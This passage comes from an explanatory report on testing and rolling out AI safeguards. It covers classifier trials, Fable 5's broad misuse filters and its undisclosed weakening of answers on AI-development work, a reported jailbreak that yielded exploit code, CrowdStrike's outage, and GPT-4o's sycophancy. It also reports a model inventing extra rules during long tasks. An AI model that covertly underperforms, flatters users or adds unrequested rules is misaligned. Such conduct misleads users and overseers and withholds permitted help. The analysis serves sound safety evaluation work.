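| Attacks on the second generation | Misses | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

### What happens after a block

Once a classifier starts blocking requests, people's reactions change the traffic it receives. A student who gets a refusal may rephrase the question twice, and if the classifier flags both new versions, one misunderstanding produces three flags. Another student may close the chat and never send the harmless questions that would have followed. The live flag rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in shadow mode.

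The same applies to people with harmful aims. During the shadow month, the new classifier's flags had no effect on answers, so they gave nobody a reason to disguise a request. The recorded traffic may contain attempts to get around older protections, but it can't show how people would adapt to the new one.

A shadow deployment also doesn't test whether the product carries out the block. During the bounty programme for the first system, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. In a shadow deployment, the classifier would appear to work perfectly because it raised the flag at the right moment. A small canary with real blocks could reveal the error, provided someone checks what users received as well as what the classifier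 decided.

### A live experiment on watermarked answers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured users' reactions directly when it tested SynthID-Text, its watermark for text from the Gemini chatbot. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. SynthID-Text slightly biases this choice, leaving a statistical pattern that detection software can later recognise, as Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?* explains.

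The watermark has a "distortionary" mode, which makes it easier to detect but slightly lowers quality, and a "non-distortionary" mode, which preserves quality even though it biases word choices. For example, if "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well, a secret key can determine which one is used, and over many keys each word still appears half the time.

The researchers analysed about 20 million Gemini answers, some watermarked and some not, and compared how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The results suggested that the non-distortionary mode did not reduce quality.

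With so many answers, even a tiny effect on the ratings would be visible. If the two groups were equal in size and 1 percent of ordinary answers received a thumbs-down, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 1.012 percent. But it can only detect problems that users rate, and a slightly clumsy sentence may annoy readers without making them click anything.

Unlike in a shadow deployment, users in this experiment received the changed answers and could respond to them. The experiment was also easy to justify, since watermarking does not cause any requests to be refused.

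The ratings don't measure how well software can detect the watermark. The researchers tested that separately, on several publicly available models. The Decoder notes that the method has weaknesses with edited text. Gemini users' ratings could not reveal this, because a student who edits an answer before handing it in has no reason to rate the watermark. A watermark could therefore pass a live quality test of any size and still fail on much of the text it should identify.

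### Checking whether the flags are right

When people check a classifier's flags, they sometimes find that very few are correct. In 2025, Amazon screened material from the public web before using it to train AI models. It reported nearly 1.1 million images and videos as suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. After human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6 percent were false positives and withdrew those reports, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases.

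OpenAI compared a new child-safety image classifier with its existing tool before releasing the classifier to other organisations on 16 November 2026. Many detection tools look for copies of known images, but this classifier examines visual features, so it can also flag new images, including those made with AI. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, it gives each image a risk score that helps reviewers choose what to look at first.

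Using images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate. For example, if the old tool flags 1,000 images and 100 of them are abusive, the new one flags 520, of which about 100 are abusive, so the share of correct flags rises from 10 to about 19 percent.

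Halving the number of images is a considerable benefit for the reviewers who have to look at them. But the comparison measures the new tool's catch rate only relative to the existing tool's. If the existing tool finds 60 percent of the abusive images, the new one finds about 60 percent too, and neither count includes the images that both miss. To find those, OpenAI needs images whose correct label it already knows, or reviewers who check a sample of unflagged uploads. The model card (OpenAI, 2026), which documents the classifier's design and testing, has separate chapters on offline evaluation, online evaluation and tests by partners.

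Three early partners reported results that are easy to confuse:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that these were production images.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

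The 72 percent measures only how often the most confident flags are right. The ban rate also depends on invideo AI's own rules, since a company may decide not to ban someone for reasons unrelated to the image. Only SafetyKit's figure is a catch rate, and it covers just one kind of material. None of the three can be compared directly with OpenAI's 48 percent.

OpenAI released the classifier in stages by organisation, free to those that apply and are approved. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST offers a free tool for both. The requirement limits the harm from false positives, because a person can look at an image before anyone reports it. The reviews also produce evidence, because each one shows whether a flag was correct. By contrast,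 a misuse classifier in a chatbot has to act within seconds, so any human review comes after it has blocked the answer.

Developers rarely publish evaluations like this one. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. In their view, OpenAI's model card gives others, for the first time, the information they need to use such a system well and improve it.

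On the same day, OpenAI announced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abusive material. When the system flags an attempt, it removes the conversation, suspends access for 24 hours and points the user to specialist help. The warning is meant to change what people do next, so OpenAI can measure its effect only by showing it to real users, ideally alongside a comparable group who do not see it.

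## What happens when a measure reaches everyone at once?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new misuse classifiers that applied to every user from the first day, although it expected them to block many harmless requests. Two years earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had crashed millions of Windows computers by sending them a faulty update all at once. Unlike Anthropic, CrowdStrike did not know of any problem in advance.

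### Why Fable 5 launched with broad safeguards

Trying Fable 5's new safeguards on 5 percent of its users and leaving the rest without them was never a sensible option. In April, Anthropic had judged an earlier model of this class too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company decided to release Fable 5 generally once it considered the new safeguards strong enough. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

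The new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. When a flagged request is harmless, a fallback inconveniences the user less than a refusal. Someone whose question about a blood test is flagged still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

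Anthropic reports that outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to one per 330 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, so Anthropic knew at launch that a determined expert might succeed.

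### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests it knew were probably harmless, an approach it calls a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch, and only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. In biology, the classifiers blocked almost everything.

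A wide margin reduces misses because a harmful request has to look much more innocent to pass. It also weakens some jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier may reach only requests inside the margin, which are harmless.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might accept so many false positives. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request is harmful with probability *p*. Letting a harmful request through does harm *L*, and wrongly blocking a harmless one does harm *C*. Blocking is the better choice on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

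*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block every request with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 of the requests just above that threshold are harmless. A fallback that halves the harm of a wrongful block lowers the threshold to about 0.05 percent, so the developer has reason to block even more requests.

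The result depends on how the developer weighs the two harms. Anthropic decided how to weigh them, but the people who got weaker answers included nurses, students and security engineers.

### How many requests the classifiers caught

Anthropic reported at launch, based on early data, that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent of traffic that Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged in their shadow deployment. For example, if a session has 20 requests and each has a 0.26 percent chance of causing a fallback, about 5 percent of sessions will include at least one fallback.

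An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to how a measure affects the people it affects most. If one session in 25 concerns biology, all the biology sessions could fall back and the average could still be below 5 percent. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* contrasts the company's figure with the immunologist Derya Unutmaz's report that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards, but both can be true.

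Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the product switched to the weaker model. By the time he published the article, the same question got a normal answer. He thinks the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after Anthropic's first corrections.

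Neither example shows how often such mistakes happened. The mistakes may also be hard to reproduce, because the classifiers check more than the text of the question. Some observers suspected that they also considered earlier conversations. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* later confirmed that they check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files. A harmless question can therefore fall back to another model because of something the user never typed. An offline test that sends one question at a time would miss this kind of false positive.

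### The restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that took effect without notifying the user. On page 13 of a 319-page safety document, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give weaker answers when it detected work on advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which would be 3,000 conversations a day on a product that handles 10 million.

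Anthropic's reason for the restriction was that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also stop people who ignore them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) admits that the severity of the risk from faster AI development is uncertain.

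Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the restriction strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to excuse monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Other critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably, because a low score might reflect the restriction rather than the model's ability.

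On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would also send flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, with a notice. The change addresses the objection about secrecy but not Howard's, because Fable 5 itself still does not do the work.

Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to find. A student who gets a weakened answer about a small classroom project may blame the model or themselves instead of reporting a false positive. If the fallback is visible, the student can complain, rephrase the question or use another tool.

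The episode affected how users understood later problems, because people who know that a company has once secretly weakened answers have some reason to suspect it again. In November 2026 some users accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied having trained the model to do so. The company said part of the trouble came from the model inventing extra rules during long tasks and keeping them after they had stopped being useful. It also acknowledged again that hiding the June restriction had been wrong.

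### The bypass and the suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

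Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. By its account, the researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The government evidently took the report more seriously when it issued the order. There was no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is, and Anthropic later began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it leads to a real attack and how easily others could discover it.

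In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, after 19 days offline. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

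A programmer who had used Fable 5 without trouble in its first three days could now find some of the same work blocked. The original safeguards had launched with the model, so they didn't take away anything people were already using.

### Narrowing the biology safeguards

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The team had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks, in which Fable 5 passes a request to another model, fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help with most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but it still passed requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology to what was by then Opus 5.

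If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as reliably as the launch version did, at least 85 percent of the launch version's biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. The share is lower if part of the 85 percent reduction comes from dangerous requests that the launch version caught and the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a catch rate with the announcement.

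*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company didn't wait for a better classifier because holding back the model until the safeguards were more precise would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". The narrower classifier came 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate. The work might have gone faster without the suspension, or more slowly without reports from users.

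Even biologists would have gained little from a delay, because they would have kept using Opus 4.8, the same model that answered them after a fallback. Launching Fable 5 with a broad measure and narrowing it later left most of them about as well off as a delay would have, and it gave other users a better model two months earlier.

After a fallback, the rest of the conversation also stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. On the API, a flagged request stops unless the customer has set up the fallback themselves. By September, Anthropic was also charging for requests that its biology classifier blocked before any answer appeared. The charge was meant to discourage organised attacks, but researchers whose harmless questions are blocked pay it too.

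The comparison changes if Anthropic could have launched a more precise classifier on the same day. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at the company, argued that restricting such abilities slows scientific progress, citing cancer and Alzheimer's research among his examples. He was mainly criticizing the restriction on AI development, but his argument also applies to biology. A narrow classifier would have helped these researchers from June. It would also have been more likely to miss someone who disguised work on a weapon as ordinary research, which Anthropic thought could be catastrophic.

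An outsider cannot easily check whether the margin had to be so wide. Anthropic supplied the figures for sessions with a fallback, traffic affected by the hidden restriction, blocked bypass attempts and the reduction in biology fallbacks. The independent evidence about false positives is limited to individual cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new cybersecurity safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic reported their verdict, and it concerns harmful requests that the safeguards miss rather than false positives.

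Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman. He hoped the company would tune them over time. Anthropic tuned the biology safeguards within two months, but it still told users in its autumn help article to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

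CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that runs a program called a sensor on each of a company's computers to detect signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe and stop malicious software that loads early in the computer's startup. An error in the kernel can crash the entire computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

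CrowdStrike released threat-detection content by a faster route. These small files specify which patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for, and the company sent them out whenever it wanted to detect a new method of attack. A staged rollout would have left some computers without the new detection for longer. CrowdStrike also regarded the files as configuration data rather than code, and had designed the sensor to cope with faulty ones. An automatic validator checked each file before release.

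The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a version of its sensor that could detect attacks using named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs that a detection rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

For months this made no difference. Every rule that CrowdStrike wrote for the feature had a wildcard in the 21st position, which matches any value, so the sensor never had to read the 21st value. The tests used wildcards there too. On 19 July the company sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific value in that position. The validator was also written for 21 values, so it passed the rule. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

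CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that several checks failed together. The company hadn't verified the number of inputs when it built the software, the sensor didn't check where the list of inputs ended, and no test had used a specific value in that position. The Stack criticised the company for relying on the validator instead of testing how such updates behaved on real machines.

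CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, according to TechTarget.

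Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others kept restarting. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that the recommended repair was simple, but someone had to do it on each machine unless the organisation could automate it.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online after nearly six days, compared with the week before, and about 99 percent after nearly eleven days, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the ones that did crash recovered more slowly than the figures suggest. If a third of all sensors had gone down, for example, 97 percent online would mean that about one in eleven of those was still offline.

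The company then repaired each failed check. It added a test that verifies the number of inputs when engineers build the software, and a check in the sensor that stops it from reading past the end of the list. It extended its automatic tests to cover specific values in every position and began to test each new rule, not just the first of its kind. It also hired two outside firms to review the code.

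The largest change was to the rollout. Threat-detection content now goes to a small canary group first and then to larger and larger groups of computers, with a waiting period after each step. Engineers look for crashes, slow machines and sudden increases in false positives, and can withdraw a rule before it spreads. Customers can also decide when and where they receive the updates.

### How the faults came to light

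| Fault | Who found it | When | Correction | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: overly broad biology blocks | Anthropic, with examples from users | Before launch | 85 percent fewer fallbacks after 59 days | Weaker answers to harmless questions |
| Fable 5: hidden restriction | Readers of the safety document | Within hours | Visible fallback announced after one day | Weakened answers without notice, lost trust |
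| Fable 5: bypass | Amazon researchers | Known to the government within three days | New classifier after 22 days | Both models suspended for all users |
| CrowdStrike: crash | Not disclosed | Within 78 minutes | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes, nearly all sensors online after 11 days | 8.5 million crashed computers |

The crash was the easiest fault to notice because the affected computers kept restarting. Full deployment exposed it quickly, but one test machine could have done so too. Finding the Fable 5 bypass required people with the skill to look for it, and people learned of the hidden restriction only because Anthropic had disclosed it and someone read page 13.

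The faults also differ in how easily the companies could undo them. Fable 5 runs on hosted services, so a corrected classifier can apply to the next request without any work by the user. CrowdStrike's file was already on customers' computers and had disabled the machines the company needed to repair.

When a hosted safeguard blocks too much, users can ask again after the developer corrects it, but the developer can't take back instructions for a weapon that it let through. Launching with a broad safeguard and narrowing it later therefore favours the mistake that is easier to repair. The hidden restriction was an exception, because users who didn't know they had received weakened answers had no reason to ask again.

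Most of the disruption to Fable 5's users came from the suspension, which affected everyone, including people who never asked about security. When a model's release depends on a safeguard, a suspected miss can disrupt users far more than a false positive.

### What a canary would have caught

A canary release, which sends an update to a few computers first, would almost certainly have caught CrowdStrike's fault. The sensor crashed Windows the next time a program performed the relevant kind of activity, so most computers that received the file probably failed soon afterwards. If, say, 90 percent of them crashed within an hour, a one-hour trial on three computers would have had a 99.9 percent chance of producing at least one crash.

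The size of the canary group would still have mattered. One percent of the affected computers is 85,000, and a random selection would have included some in hospitals and airports. Starting with CrowdStrike's own machines, as the company already did for the sensor software, could have revealed the fault before the update reached any customer. Cybersecurity Dive also concluded from the preliminary review that the company needed to test these updates internally and then release them to a canary group. Engineers would also have had to watch for machines that stopped responding, because a crashed computer may not send an error report.

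The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods, so waiting an hour would probably have made no difference to most customers. A delay might matter more for a rule against an attack already in progress.

But staging had already missed the underlying mismatch once. The sensor version that contained it went through the normal staged rollout in February, and four rules for the new feature worked without trouble in March and April. None of those rules used the 21st value, so running them on more computers or for longer would not have revealed the fault. To find it, a canary release had to test the new rule in the July update. CrowdStrike cited the earlier rules' success as one of its reasons for trusting that update.

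A canary could have measured how often Fable 5's classifiers blocked ordinary questions. If mistakes as obvious as the one about protein occurred once in 10,000 conversations, a 1 percent canary on the imaginary product would probably have included one within seven hours. Anthropic could then have corrected some of them before the full launch. But the canary would have had to limit access to the model as well as the safeguard, so the other 99 percent of users would have waited for Fable 5. A shadow deployment on an existing model's traffic could have found many of the same mistakes without that delay.

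A canary release to a small share of users probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with the hidden restriction. The safeguard worked as Anthropic intended and users couldn't see it, so neither error rates nor complaints would have pointed to the problem. Critics objected to the decision itself, and Anthropic could have learned of their objections by showing the plan to outside researchers before the launch.

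A canary release to a random 1 percent of users might have missed the bypass if none of them was trying to break the safeguards. Early access for skilled researchers would have improved the chances of catching it. Starting small would not necessarily have prevented the suspension either. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of selected organisations, and they lost access on the same day as the public.

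The 1 July classifier was a more natural candidate for a canary release, since it replaced an existing classifier and was known to block more harmless coding requests than the old one. But keeping the old classifier for a comparison group would have left that group open to the bypass that had led to the suspension. Anthropic could instead have applied the new classifier to everyone and run the old one in shadow on the same requests. Each request that only the new classifier flagged would have been either an attack the old one missed or an additional false positive, and reviewers could have checked a sample to tell which.

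The main risk of the August biology update was that the new classifier would miss harmful requests the old one caught. A canary release, which applies the new classifier to a small share of traffic first, limits this risk when the old classifier still covers the rest. Anthropic introduced the update in steps. According to its help article, the new classifier first reached the company's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, and the versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow.

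## Why can a trial succeed and the full launch still fail?

Every staged rollout relies on the assumption that results from the first stage also hold for later ones. A larger sample makes rare failures easier to find, but it doesn't make this assumption true. A trial can mislead a developer because:

- it measures the wrong thing
- its users differ from the rest
- other products have different prompts, tools or conversation lengths
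- it ends too early
- several changes interact
- some effects appear only at scale

Attackers who change their methods can also spoil a forecast, even if none of these problems occurs.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after it had done well in a trial. The update was not a safety measure, but a safeguard could fail in the same ways, and OpenAI documented the case unusually well.

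### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed such updates. Offline evaluations measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat quality and personality. Experienced staff talked with the model at length to judge how it behaved. Safety evaluations tested mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause, and also covered answers about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. It compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and use of the product with those of users on the old version.

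The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

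The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

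A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The fault was common, so even a small trial must have included many examples of it, but people often like answers that agree with them. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI trained the model partly to earn good ratings and then treated good ratings as evidence that the model had improved.

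The trial could have revealed the problem if someone had graded the answers for sycophancy. If 5 percent of the old model's answers were sycophantic and 10 percent of the new model's were, then by the usual sample-size formula, about 430 graded answers from each version would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). He was writing after the rollback, when it was clear that the testers had been right. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how strong a warning their unease was.

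User ratings can mislead in the opposite direction when the change is a safeguard. If a new measure makes a chatbot less likely to agree with someone who is having delusions, that person may give it a thumbs-down because the measure is working. A developer can test its metrics beforehand by including a deliberately bad version in an offline comparison. If raters prefer a version the team knows is too flattering, their ratings can't show whether a new safeguard reduces flattery.

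### Changes that looked good separately

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

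A simplified example shows how two harmless changes can combine to cause harm. Suppose that training scores each answer on quality and on expected user ratings. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the ratings receive:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
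| 20 percent | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 30 percent | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 40 percent | 0.70 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 20 percent and two teams each propose adding 10 points, both changes pass when tested alone because the honest answer still scores higher at 30 percent. Together, they raise the weight to 40 percent, and training begins to favour flattery.

This interaction may explain why the model became sycophantic, but not why the trial didn't reveal the sycophancy. OpenAI combines the separate changes into one model before the final evaluations, so the interaction was present in the version that A/B test users received, but the metrics didn't show it as a fault.

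A safeguard's trial may not include the other changes it will interact with after launch. For example, if one team tests a classifier while another separately tests a memory feature, the problem may appear only after both launch, when old notes saved by the memory feature cause the classifier to flag harmless questions. Ten simultaneous changes produce 45 possible pairs, which is usually too many to test one by one. It is more practical to test the exact combination that will launch, and to repeat the test if another team changes the product in the meantime. If the combination fails, engineers can remove one change at a time to find the cause.

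### Effects that take longer than the trial

In its first statement about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer just after reading it, so it can't show whether the same person relies on the chatbot too heavily three months later.

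A safeguard can also seem better in a short trial than it is. People may read a new warning carefully the first few times and then learn to click past it. Results can depend on the time of year too. If a developer tests an age predictor in August, few conversations will be about homework, which might be one of the best clues that a user is a minor.

Before the trial, the developer can estimate how long the harm takes to develop and how often users will encounter the measure in that time. If the effect is weaker in the last week than in the first, the average for the whole trial overstates the effect users will get later. When waiting months would leave too many people unprotected, the developer can launch earlier and keep following the first group.

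### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let users who wanted to give feedback join an "alpha" phase before some launches. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

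The clearest progress has been in evaluation. In April 2025, research on emotional reliance was not yet part of OpenAI's deployment process. By October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included new tests for it and compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an updated one. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI has since worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop another benchmark, which also covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress.

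The newer models also seem less sycophantic. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and reports that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends also cites outside research, including a study from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Some users still complain. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five ways its writer tried to make ChatGPT flatter him and reaches a more favourable view than those users, but such informal tests can't settle the question.

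OpenAI can now also replay past conversations with a new model before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that this method correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time. OpenAI considers it suitable for any property of a deployed model, which would include sycophancy. But a replay produces only the next answer, so it can't show how months of flattery affect someone.

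Most published results still come from offline tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the safety document for a later model, says its figures come from offline tests unless otherwise noted. Better scores also measure only the models, so they don't show whether OpenAI would now act on a few testers' unease and hold back an update that users liked, the choice it faced in April 2025.

### When the first users differ from the rest

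Developers often begin with volunteers, business customers or a single country instead of a random sample of users. OpenAI's alpha phase, for instance, attracts people who want to give feedback. They may notice more problems than most users, but they may also use ChatGPT differently.

Even if a classifier treats every group exactly as it did in the trial, its overall false positive rate can change because the groups have different sizes. The overall rate is

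*F* = *s*₁ × *f*₁ + *s*₂ × *f*₂ + …

where *s* is each group's share of conversations and *f* is the false positive rate in that group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of chemistry students' conversations and 0.02 percent of everyone else's. Among business customers, where chemistry students account for one conversation in 1,000, the overall rate is about 0.022 percent. Among the public, where they account for one in 50, it is about 0.06 percent, nearly three times as high.

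A developer who knows these shares can correct the forecast before the launch, but only by assuming that chemistry students in the trial resemble those outside it. Economists have tested a similar assumption on a much larger scale than any published safeguard trial.

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied the American company Opower, which worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave advice on saving energy. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials had involved 8.6 million households and 58 suppliers. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites, with about 508,000 households, to predict the average saving in the next 101.

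Two methods predicted that households in the later sites would reduce their electricity use by about 1.67 percent and about 1.92 percent, but the average reduction was only 1.26 percent. For a national programme, these errors would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Both methods adjusted for household differences, such as income and house size, where these affected the results. Adjusting for electric heating made the second method's forecast worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the first ten sites and were more common in the later sites, so the method predicted larger savings there, but the actual savings were smaller.

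Allcott found several reasons for the decline. Suppliers often began with households that used a lot of electricity and therefore had more to save. Each new group of customers a supplier added saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than its previous group. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more strongly. For-profit suppliers mostly joined later and achieved smaller savings, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to the letters.

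Little of the difference between early and late suppliers seems to have been deliberate. At first, neither Opower nor the suppliers knew much about where the letters would work best. The suppliers' measured characteristics explained just under a third of the decline over time, so even a careful comparison of early and late sites would have left most of the decline unexplained.

Allcott's results still support controlled trials. A randomised trial at one site predicted the savings at another better than a non-experimental estimate made at that second site, such as a before-and-after comparison. He also found that a few randomly chosen sites could improve the forecast considerably, while statistical corrections based on supplier characteristics were unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. So a developer that begins with five countries has little chance of correcting for all their differences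 afterwards. It would do better to choose the first countries or business customers at random, or at least to include some that are reluctant to take part.

The size of the error Allcott found doesn't carry over to AI safeguards, because a letter saves energy only if a household acts on it, while a classifier gives the same text the same score in every country. Early results are more likely to mislead when a measure depends on how people react, as warnings do, or on the mix of requests. They could also be too pessimistic. For example, if a developer first applied a cyber classifier to security companies, it would block far more legitimate work than it would among the public.

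### Products with different prompts, tools and conversations

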